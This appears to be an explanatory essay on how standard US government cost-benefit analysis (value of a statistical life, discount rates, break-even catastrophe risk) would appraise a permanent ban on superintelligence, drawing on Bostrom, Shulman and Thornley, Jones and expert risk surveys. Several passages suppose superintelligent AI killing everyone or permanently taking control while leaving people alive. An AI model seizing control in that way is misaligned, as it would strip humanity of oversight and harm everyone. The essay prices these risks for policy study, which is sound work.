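# Standard government cost-benefit analysis of a permanent ban on superintelligence

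## The proposed ban and the rules of government appraisal

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet, but several companies are openly trying to build one. Some researchers expect it to cure most diseases, slow or stop ageing and make people much richer. Others expect it to kill everyone, and many think either outcome is possible. A permanent ban is an enforced prohibition on building superintelligence, with no end date and no condition for lifting it. It would remove both the danger and the benefits.

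People mostly argue about a permanent ban on superintelligence in terms of extinction and the far future. Governments have a more ordinary tool, cost-benefit analysis, which expresses a policy's gains and losses in money and compares the totals. Before an agency tightens a limit on soot, for example, its economists estimate how many deaths the limit would prevent, assign a monetary value to preventing them, give less weight to later effects, and compare the total with what the industry and its customers would pay. The same method could also be applied to a ban on superintelligence.

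Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, recommend standard cost-benefit analysis for nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, partly for political reasons. Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, can justify almost any spending against extinction, including extreme sacrifices by people now alive for a minuscule cut in risk, and voters will not accept that. Cost-benefit analysis requires only the premise that present people's lives matter, and officials already use it. But the measures the paper lists, such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and safer laboratories, require little besides money. A ban on superintelligence may also shorten lives, if superintelligence would have extended them, so the method that justifies a vaccine programme may or may not justify a ban.

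### Permanent, indefinite and temporary bans

The decision has two possible outcomes, that somebody eventually builds superintelligence or that nobody ever does. Most people who call for prohibition want something less final than a permanent ban.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case for a ban on superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes their proposal as a treaty of unlimited duration that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms worldwide. They regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses should help humanity through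 the transition. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition only until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

A temporary ban, or pause, has an end date, while an indefinite ban lasts until some condition is met. The *Statement* calls for an indefinite ban. The treaty's stated duration is permanent, but its proponents hope that a condition for ending it will eventually be met. A strictly permanent ban would go further than either proposal, because no date or condition would end it.

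A permanent ban and a pause need different calculations. A pause gives time for safety research and then lets those still alive enjoy any benefits. Much of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait when safety work reduces the risk but 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. A permanent ban forgoes the benefits for good, so it is the right choice only if it is better than building at any date, including a later one when engineers know more. The appraisal should therefore use the catastrophe risk at the best available time to build, with an allowance for those who die waiting for it. The catastrophe risk at that time may be much lower than the risk of building this year.

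### The parts of an appraisal

American appraisals follow a standard format. A typical example is *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in October for a rule on oil and gas wells. It contains a baseline, a profile of the industry, a model of demand and supply, compliance costs, and effects on emissions and health, and it ends with a comparison of costs and benefits and a list of uncertainties. Its headline estimates cover 2027 to 2050. A permanent ban has no end date, so assumptions about later effects would matter far more than they do in the EPA analysis.

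The baseline is the world against which the analyst measures a change. Agencies normally use the world without the new rule. For a ban on superintelligence, it is easier to use the world with the ban in force and ask what happens there to health, income and other risks. This choice does not affect the size of the difference between the two worlds. Bostrom insists that the world with the ban is still dangerous, because everyone now alive keeps ageing and technologies other than AI bring their own risks. Medicine would go on improving without superintelligence, but how fast depends on how much the ban covers. A ban confined to superintelligence would leave narrower AI free to help with drug discovery, whereas the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose also covers computing infrastructure and research on algorithms, and so would give up some of that help.

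Standing determines whose gains and losses count in the appraisal. For American agencies, the rule comes from Circular A-4, the manual on regulatory analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Hay and Xie (2023) quote the 2003 edition, which has agencies focus on "benefits and costs that accrue to citizens and residents of the United States" and report effects beyond the borders separately. Superintelligence would kill or cure people everywhere, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US appraisal on these terms would leave about 96% of the people affected out of its main total. There is also a large dispute over whether people not yet born have standing.

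According to EPA's web page *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a policy passes the cost-benefit test if its total benefits exceed its total costs. The winners could then, in principle, compensate the losers and still be better off. The test doesn't require them to pay this compensation, and under a ban on superintelligence they couldn't. For example, an 85-year-old woman who would have lived to see a cure for her illness without the ban can't be compensated after she dies. EPA concedes that the test ignores how gains and losses are distributed, and says officials should also consider other factors, including ethics, enforceability, legal consistency and feasibility.

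The last piece is the break-even risk. Nobody knows the catastrophe risk, written *p*, which is the chance that superintelligence, if built, kills everyone (or the expected share of people it kills), and published guesses run from a few per cent to near certainty. An analyst can get round this by asking how high *p* would have to be for the ban to win. Let *B* be the value, to everyone with standing, of the lives they would lead under the ban, and *G* the value of their lives if superintelligence turns out well. Catastrophe leaves nothing to value. Building is then worth (1 − *p*) × *G*, the ban is worth *B*, and the two are equal at

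*p\** = 1 − *B*/*G*.

If the risk is above *p\**, the ban is the better choice. Bostrom's simplest model, for example, assumes that people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence, and 1,400 years with it if medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. These figures count years of life but not income, and they give a year in the distant future the same weight as next year.

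The formula depends only on the ratio of *B* to *G*. If both consisted only of years of life, the price of a year would cancel out. The analyst needs that price if either *B* or *G* also includes incomes or the cost of enforcing the ban.

### Who has to carry out an appraisal

In the United States, the duty to analyze costs and benefits comes mainly from presidential orders. Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires a formal analysis for "major" regulations, those expected to affect the economy by $100 million or more. EPA knows of only one federal environmental law, the Safe Drinking Water Act, that explicitly requires cost-benefit analysis. Most environmental laws do not require it, and the air quality provisions of the Clean Air Act forbid it. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 requires it more generally for rules that impose heavy spending on state, local and tribal governments or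 on private firms. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026), a paper from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), puts the current threshold at $193 million in a single year. The act also requires agencies to consider a reasonable number of alternatives, and the obvious alternatives to a permanent ban are an indefinite ban and a temporary one.

Courts enforce these rules loosely. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not call a rule on mercury from power plants "appropriate and necessary" without considering its cost, but left open how to weigh cost against benefit. The National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) traces the rule's later reversals. When the EPA repealed the 2024 version, it reported industry's savings in dollars but declined to put a dollar value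 on the health benefits. Environmental groups and a coalition of states have challenged the repeal in court, and one question is whether an agency that can price those benefits may leave them out. If an appraisal of a superintelligence ban priced the lost income but not the deaths a catastrophe would cause, it would reject the ban however likely the catastrophe was.

The requirement expanded in 2026. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*, dozens of agencies that used to make rules independently must now coordinate them with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that reviews regulations. The change followed a Supreme Court ruling that the president may remove the heads of these agencies at will. Some specialists want the requirement to apply to fewer rules. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should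 Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reports that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that the analysis gives no useful guidance on tax and benefit rules because it ignores redistribution, which is the whole purpose of those rules.

These rules would not require an appraisal of a ban made by act of Congress or treaty, because neither is an agency rule. The regulations that put the ban into effect would fall under the order, but legislators would already have made the main decision. The analysis is of interest mostly because it applies to superintelligence the standards that governments already apply to other policies.

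### The price of a small risk

Those standards start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total that people pay for small risk reductions expected to save one life among them. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. On average, this would prevent one death, so the VSL is the total they would pay, 10,000 × $1,180, or $11.8 million. Dividing one person's payment by the risk reduction, $1,180 ÷ 0.0001, gives the same figure. In EPA's illustration, 100,000 people each pay $100 for a reduction of 1 in 100,000, which gives a VSL of $10 million.

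Economists estimate the VSL from how people treat small risks in everyday life. They look at how much extra employers pay for dangerous jobs, what buyers spend on car safety options or smoke detectors, and how people answer survey questions. EPA stresses that the figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, and it once proposed dropping the term because it gave that impression. The risks in EPA's rules are also small, up to about 1 in 1,000 a year. A catastrophe risk of 5% is fifty times the top of that range, so an appraisal of superintelligence has to apply the VSL to risks much larger than the ones economists used to measure it.

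The $11.8 million in the example was the US Department of Transportation's official figure for 2021. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in an update effective from March 2026, gives $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The whole increase comes from rises in prices and real incomes. Kearsley gives almost the same central value for HHS, with a low estimate of less than half that value and a high estimate of one and a half times it. EPA's figure seems to differ from the others only because the agency states it in 2006 prices.

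| Agency | Central VSL | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | base year 2025 |
| HHS | $14.1 million | deaths prevented in 2026, in 2025 dollars; range $6.6 million to $21.5 million |
| EPA | $7.4 million | 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of the analysis |

American consumer prices rose by roughly 60% between 2006 and 2025, so EPA's figure is just under $12 million in 2025 dollars, before any adjustment for higher incomes.

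The agreement between the departments is weaker evidence for their figures than it looks. EPA's number is based on 26 studies that it assembled for a 1997 report to Congress, and EPA (2024) acknowledges in its guidelines for economic analysis that the data are dated and may reflect obsolete preferences about risk and income. Agencies also have reasons to keep their figures close to one another's. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance on the VSL that it had adopted less than two years before, citing, among other reasons, misalignment with the rest of the federal government and a heightened risk of litigation. HHS's range, whose top value is more than three times its bottom one, probably better reflects what economists know.

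To appraise a policy that lengthens lives, an agency also needs the value of a life-year, which is the amount of money it assigns to one added year of life. HHS derives this value from the VSL. The average person in the underlying studies is 40 and has 40.7 years left. Discounting later years at 3% a year reduces those 40.7 years to the equivalent of 23.1, and dividing the VSL of $14.1 million by 23.1 gives Kearsley's central value of $611,000 per life-year. At 7%, the equivalent is 13.7 years and the value rises to $1,030,000. Without discounting, it would be about $346,000. Because the value of a life-year depends on the discount rate, an appraisal that derived the value at one rate and discounted at another would be inconsistent.

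The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's appraisal manual, values a year of life in full health at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. HHS's nearest equivalent, at a 3% discount rate, is $726,000. After adjusting for inflation and the exchange rate, the British figure is still less than a fifth of the American one. The break-even formula implies that this difference would not matter if the ban affected only lives, but it matters a good deal where the appraisal trades lives against income.

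### Discounting, and the rates in force

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which the weight given to later effects falls. At a rate *r*, a dollar that arrives in *t* years is worth 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. The usual justification is that money can earn a return. At 3%, 31 cents invested now grows to a dollar in 40 years, so an investor should be indifferent between 31 cents now and a dollar then. Over the life of a permanent policy, small differences in the rate lead to very large differences in the weight given to later effects.

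| Rate on money | $1 in 10 years | $1 in 40 years | $1 in 100 years | $1 every year for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.82 | $0.45 | $0.14 | $50 |
| 3% | $0.74 | $0.31 | $0.05 | $33 |
| 7% | $0.51 | $0.07 | $0.001 | $14 |

The last column is the most relevant to a permanent ban. If superintelligence would have added a fixed sum to national income every year, the loss is worth 50 times that sum at a 2% discount rate but only 14 times at 7%.

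The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 requires American agencies to report results at discount rates of 7%, roughly the return on private investment, and 3%, roughly the rate at which consumers trade present for future spending. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced it with an edition that set a single default rate of 2% and gave agencies more room to consider effects on foreigners. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new edition applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, and OMB rescinded it that February. President Trump had told OMB's director to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 edition in an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025).

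The 2003 edition, with its discount rates of 3% and 7%, is therefore the one in force in late 2026. HHS follows it in practice, since Kearsley cites the 2003 text and reports every life-year value at those two rates. EDGI, an advocacy group that tracks federal environmental data, questions in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* whether an executive order could lawfully undo the 2023 edition, and points to the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. OMB cited that statute, along with Executive Order 12866, as authority for the Circular when it announced the 2023 text. Under the 2003 edition, agencies may add a sensitivity test at a lower rate, provided it stays above zero, when a rule has important effects across generations. A permanent ban would surely qualify.

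OMB publishes another set of rates each year under the similarly named Circular A-94. The latest, issued in March (OMB 2026), apply to cost-effectiveness studies and lease-or-buy decisions, not to the analysis of regulations.

### A rate for money is not a rate for life-years

The reasons for discounting money do not apply to years of life. One reason is that money can be invested, so a dollar earning 3% a year grows to about three dollars by 2066, but a year of health cannot be invested. The other is that people expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. A year of life will be just as long when people are richer, and if anything its dollar value will rise, because richer people pay more to stay alive.

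Official practice allows for this through the VSL. HHS assumes that the VSL grows at the same rate as real earnings, which the Congressional Budget Office projects to be 1.117% a year over the long run. Kearsley's central value therefore rises from $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026 to $15.6 million for 2035, in constant dollars. An analyst then discounts the larger figure to the present. Growth in the VSL counteracts the discounting, so the effective discount rate on life-years is (1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*) − 1, or roughly *r* − *g*, where *r* is the discount rate for money and *g* is the growth rate of the VSL.

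If the money rate is 3% and the VSL rises by 2% a year, preventing a death 40 years from now is valued at $31.1 million in that year. Discounted at 3%, that is $9.5 million today, about two-thirds of the value of preventing a death this year, and the effective rate on lives is just under 1%. With HHS's slower VSL growth, the present value is $6.7 million and the effective rate is about 1.9%. An analyst who used the same 3% rate but forgot to include VSL growth would get $4.3 million, less than half of the $9.5 million.

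The Green Book reaches a similar result by a different method. Its 2022 edition builds the general discount rate of 3.5% from 0.5% for impatience, 1% for the risk of catastrophe or other shocks that would wipe out a policy's returns, and 2% for rising incomes. For health effects, it leaves out the 2% for rising incomes and uses 1.5%. Both rates decline slowly for effects more than 30 years away. In an appraisal of superintelligence, *p* already accounts for catastrophe, so an analyst who also kept the 1% could count some of the same danger twice.

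The revoked 2023 Circular discounted money at 2% a year. If the VSL also rose by 2% a year, the effective discount rate on life-years would be zero. Each future year of life would then count as much as the present one, and the total would be finite only because people eventually die.

Bostrom also discounts life-years in some of his models, at 3% for instance, though he treats the rate purely as impatience. He finds that where life after superintelligence is longer but no better, discounting always favours a later launch. His example shows how much the rate matters for a ban. If a person's yearly risk of death is constant at *m*, and life-years are discounted at rate *d*, the expected discounted years ahead are 1/(*m* + *d*). Forty years of remaining life correspond to a yearly risk of 2.5%, and 1,400 years to 0.07%. With these values, the break-even risk *p\** is 97% with no discounting,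 69% at 1% and 44% at 3%. At a catastrophe risk of 50%, an analyst who applied the 3% rate for money directly to years of life would therefore recommend the ban, while one who used the same money rate but let the VSL rise by 2% a year would recommend building.

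## Pricing the deaths a ban would prevent

The main benefit of a ban on superintelligence is the deaths it would prevent. Shulman and Thornley put a monetary value on such deaths when they assess whether the US government should pay for a ten-year package of measures against global catastrophes caused by nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

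Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people during that time, so an event that kills 5 billion would kill at least five-ninths of them. They assume that Americans would die in the same proportion, so the package would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives would be worth $1.27 trillion if the risk fell immediately. Shulman and Thornley place the whole benefit at the end of the decade and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. The package would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes the cost-benefit test.

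Most of these choices count against the package. Shulman and Thornley find it more reasonable to assume a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, which together give a benefit of $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The cut in risk is the weakest number, because no data support it. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and they judge that the measures would avert a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. On the cautious assumptions, the package would still break even if it averted a catastrophe in about 1 in 1,600.

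Much of the money would go to biosecurity, including a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. The nuclear measures include taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert. For AI, Shulman and Thornley recommend spending up to $10 billion on research into getting systems to do what people intend, understanding how they work inside, and governance. They do not include a ban, and they mention slowing down dangerous technologies only as something a strongly longtermist government might do.

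### The same calculation for a ban

A ban removes all of the catastrophe risk *p*. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, the five-ninths no longer applies, and the American deaths prevented are worth *p* × 330 million × $11.8 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones puts American GDP per person at about $85,000, or roughly $28 trillion for 330 million people.

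| Catastrophe risk | Expected American deaths | Value at $11.8 million each | Years of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 330,000 | $3.9 trillion | 0.14 |
| 1% | 3.3 million | $39 trillion | 1.4 |
| 10% | 33 million | $389 trillion | 14 |
| 20% | 66 million | $779 trillion | 28 |

At a catastrophe risk of 0.7%, the prevented deaths are worth a full year of American output. Using the department's current VSL of $14.2 million would raise every total by a fifth. Discounting lowers the totals. If the catastrophe came in ten years, the $389 trillion would be worth $290 trillion today at a 3% discount rate and $198 trillion at 7%, ignoring any growth in the VSL. Nobody could pay 14 years of GDP, and the VSL is derived from much smaller risks. Still, if lost income and enforcement were the only costs of a ban, they would have to be enormous to outweigh a catastrophe risk of even a few per cent.

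### The probability the calculation needs

Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century. Ord put the chance that someone builds human-level AI by 2120 at 50% and the chance of existential catastrophe if they do at 20%, then multiplied the two. The break-even formula compares building superintelligence with banning it, so it needs a number like the 20%, which assumes the AI is built.

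An analyst can use the 10% if the benefits of superintelligence get the same treatment. Let *q* be the chance that somebody would build superintelligence without a ban. As before, *G* is the value of people's lives if it turns out well and *B* their value under the ban. Leaving superintelligence legal is then better than the ban by

*q* × [(1 − *p*) × *G* − *B*].

The sign of this expression does not depend on *q*, so neither does the break-even risk. Setting Ord's 10% against the full benefits of superintelligence, as if those were certain to arrive, would be a mistake because it would halve the danger but not the benefits. Unlike the danger and the benefits, the cost of enforcement does not scale with *q*, because the government pays it even if nobody could have built superintelligence anyway.

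Ord's 20% isn't quite *p* either. It is conditional on human-level AI, a lower threshold than superintelligence, and it covers existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential but don't necessarily kill everyone. For example, AI systems might take control permanently but leave people alive. The VSL covers only deaths, so an analyst would have to value that loss separately.

The break-even formula can also cover a loss of control that people survive. If *D* is the value of the lives they would lead afterward and *p* is the chance of that outcome, building is worth (1 − *p*) × *G* + *p* × *D*, and the break-even risk becomes (*G* − *B*)/(*G* − *D*). In the earlier example, where people have 40 years left and superintelligence would add 20, the break-even risk was 33% when the bad outcome was death. It would be 50% if people survived and their remaining lives were worth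 half as much as under the ban. It would drop below 33% only if life under the AI systems were worse than death.

### Estimates of the catastrophe risk

Hardly any published estimates measure *p* in the required sense. The research group AI Impacts runs the largest survey, polling authors at leading machine-learning venues. In its general question, it asks for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a paper about a Harvard debate audience, reproduces this wording. In 2023 the median answer to the AI Impacts question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

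AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026, from answers it collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. An analyst who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because expected deaths depend on how high the highest answers are. Using the mean instead of the median raises the value of the American deaths from $389 trillion to $713 trillion.

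These answers deserve only moderate trust. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. It thinks its sample probably has too few staff from the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the same round, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

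Forecasters tend to give lower figures. On the prediction site Metaculus, the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to an updated version of Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). This question comes closer to counting deaths, but it still isn't conditional on anyone building superintelligence.

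*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual experts' estimates of the probability of "doom", which range from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, is at 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is at 10–25%. They do not all mean the same thing by "doom". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, was more specific in September 2026. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he told the BBC a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

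Experts may disagree partly because of what they have read. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Growiec and Prettner draw on his work to describe two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and gives low risk estimates, and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high ones. If that is right, few people's own estimates are close to an average of 10% or 18%.

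Some prominent probability estimates are for a different event. In a study by MIT researchers, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe in this study means over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, so a 10% chance of that many deaths adds almost nothing to *p*.

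To estimate *p* from the survey answers, an analyst would have to adjust the answers upward, because some respondents doubt that superintelligence will ever exist, and downward, because some of the outcomes the survey asked about leave people alive. Nobody has measured the size of either correction. It seems sensible to run the appraisal with values of *p* from 1% to at least 20% and see where the conclusion changes.

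### Spending on safety while AI goes ahead

Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He then makes a calculation much like the one in the table. At $10 million per statistical life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year, assuming the spending would eliminate the risk.

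It probably wouldn't, so Jones builds a model. A typical person divides income between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*, and chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*,

where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, *δ*(*x*) the chance of extinction at the end of the period, *β* a discount factor and *V* the value of life afterwards. In his baseline, the period lasts ten years, the risk without spending is 1%, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable half. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with other values, and starting risks of up to 2%, the average is 8.1% of GDP. A third of the runs recommend spending nothing, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

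The baseline result seems inconsistent with Jones's own price for a life. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person. That would cut the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per statistical life. The likely cause is that the model measures spending in ten-year blocks of income but counts the value of a life, 180 years of consumption, as 180 of those blocks. With consistent units, the first dollar of spending in the baseline would return only about 40 cents. Spending would become worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, still well below the researchers' median of 10%.

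The answer also depends heavily on how much safety spending reduces risk. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion, about 1.4% of one year's GDP, to cut risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, though that covers three kinds of catastrophe. In Jones's baseline, the same sum would cut AI risk by about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much. In slides from July 2025, Jones lists the evidence on the effectiveness of safety spending among his open questions.

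If governments could enforce a ban, it would avoid that uncertainty and remove the half of the risk that Jones assumes no spending can reduce. But safety spending in his model leaves the rest of the future unchanged, including any rapid growth from AI. A ban would change that future, so a government cannot use his percentages to decide how much to pay for one.

### The particle accelerator precedent

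An earlier appraisal did consider shutting down a technology that might end the world. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island opened in 2000, some people feared it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into similar matter. Richard Posner, a federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, later worked out whether the collider was worth running. Johnson (2009) sets out his figures in *The Black Hole Case*.

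Posner put the collider's benefits at $2.1 billion over ten years and its costs at $1.7 billion. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year, or 1 in a million over the decade, and put the discounted cost of human extinction at $500 trillion. This added an expected loss of $500 million, so the collider's total costs exceeded its benefits by $100 million.

Posner estimated the cost of extinction by valuing each life at $50,000, multiplying by 6 billion people, doubling the result to allow for future generations, and then discounting it. Wage studies at the time suggested about $5 million a life. Posner used a hundredth of that because he thought people's willingness to pay falls faster than the risk does, and that they might ask for no compensation at all for minuscule risks.

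Johnson objects that death is the same loss however unlikely it was, and that people who neglect tiny risks are being irrational. He argues that an appraisal should correct for that irrationality, but Posner built it into his. At $5 million a life, extinction would cost $30 quadrillion even without counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of it would cost $30 billion, far more than the collider could be worth.

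The objection is slightly too simple, because the amount people will pay per unit of risk reduction can vary with the size of the risk. But in Posner's version, a thousand measures that each removed a one-in-a-million risk would, oddly, be worth far less in total than a single measure that removed a 1-in-1,000 risk, although they would save the same number of people. Agencies avoid this by using one VSL for risks of all sizes.

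Posner's reason for valuing a life at $50,000 applies only to minuscule risks, so it doesn't support a low price on deaths from superintelligence. For large risks he expected a higher value, and thought people might demand an infinite sum to accept a one-in-two chance of death. Using $50,000 a life would cut the cost of a 10% catastrophe risk to Americans from $389 trillion to $1.65 trillion.

Johnson also shows how much the result depends on its assumptions. When he raised the collider's benefits to $3 billion and lowered the value of a life to $35,000, he found a net gain of $1.1 billion. He concluded that cost-benefit analysis is of little help in such cases. That seems too strong for superintelligence, where a risk of several per cent gives a very large expected loss at any official VSL, but his warning against trusting a single total still applies.

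### Deaths a ban fails to prevent

Nobody expected the collider to save lives, so every death in Posner's appraisal counted towards closing it. Superintelligence might save many lives, so an analyst who applies the same formula to a ban, and counts only the deaths the ban would prevent, leaves out the deaths that superintelligence might have prevented. This is the main error to look for in any appraisal of a ban.

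Counting only the deaths a ban would prevent omits the deaths that superintelligence might prevent. Shulman and Thornley calculate that 6.45% of Americans now alive, about 21 million people, will die over the next decade for reasons other than a global catastrophe. They also acknowledge, when discussing longtermist policy, that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of cures for diseases. If superintelligence would halve those 21 million deaths when it went well, a ban would fail to prevent about 10.6 million of them. At $11.8 million each, those deaths are worth $126 trillion, as much as the ban would save at a catastrophe risk of 3.2%. Jones likewise argues in his slides that only the total risk of death matters, whether from cancer or AI.

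Counting deaths over ten years is arbitrary. Nearly all of today's 330 million Americans will die within a century under a ban, so the number of deaths the ban fails to prevent depends on when the analyst stops counting. It also depends on whether a cure that gives a patient five more years counts as preventing a death or only delaying it. Counting years of life avoids the problem because it measures exactly how much time a cure adds.

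## Pricing the years of life a ban would forgo

Counting the life-years a ban would forgo requires estimating how much longer people would live under the ban and how much longer they would live if superintelligence went well. Bostrom uses 40 and 1,400 years in his go/no-go model, in which the world either launches superintelligence at once or never does. These figures put the break-even risk at 97%. He gets the 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of roughly 73, and rounding the difference. He gets the 1,400 from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is 0.05 to 0.08% a year. He uses 0.07%, and 1 ÷ 0.0007 is about 1,400.

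The two ends of the mortality range imply lifespans of 1,250 and 2,000 years, but the threshold only changes from 97% to 98%. Bostrom calls his figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. He also assumes, much less cautiously, that the new medicine works and that everyone has it from the day of the launch.

### Why the baseline is not safe

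Bostrom argues that a ban is not the safe choice, and a threshold of 97% looks absurd to anyone who thinks it is. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, most of them within a few decades. He therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and compares the choice to that of a patient with advanced heart disease who must decide whether to have a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up, and he can expect to live only several more months. The operation might kill him, but if it works, he gains many years in better health.

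The choice about superintelligence has the same structure as a heart patient's choice about surgery. But the patient decides only for himself, and his surgeon knows roughly how often the operation fails, whereas nobody has a failure rate for superintelligence.

Bostrom adds that people under a ban would face growing dangers from technologies other than AI. These make little difference to the total. If such dangers had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, and superintelligence would remove them, the yearly death rate under the ban would rise from 2.5% to 2.6%, with nearly all of it still due to ageing and ordinary disease.

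Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, in which superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because it never solves ageing. For both cases, he calculates the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe under three assumptions about how good life would be afterwards.

| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
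| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The bottom row shows how much depends on rejuvenation, but a government appraisal would have trouble using the last two columns. Health economists measure quality of life on a scale where a year in full health counts as 1, so quality could double only if people today averaged 0.5 or less. If they averaged 0.85, perfect health for everyone would raise the 33% to 43%. Higher incomes could also make life better, but an appraisal prices those separately.

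### Discounting the added years

In an appendix, Bostrom adds a discount rate on life-years, *r*. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate under the ban, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Expected discounted years are then 1/(*m*₀ + *r*) under the ban and 1/(*m*₁ + *r*) after a successful launch, so the break-even risk is

*p\** = 1 − (*m*₁ + *r*)/(*m*₀ + *r*) = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

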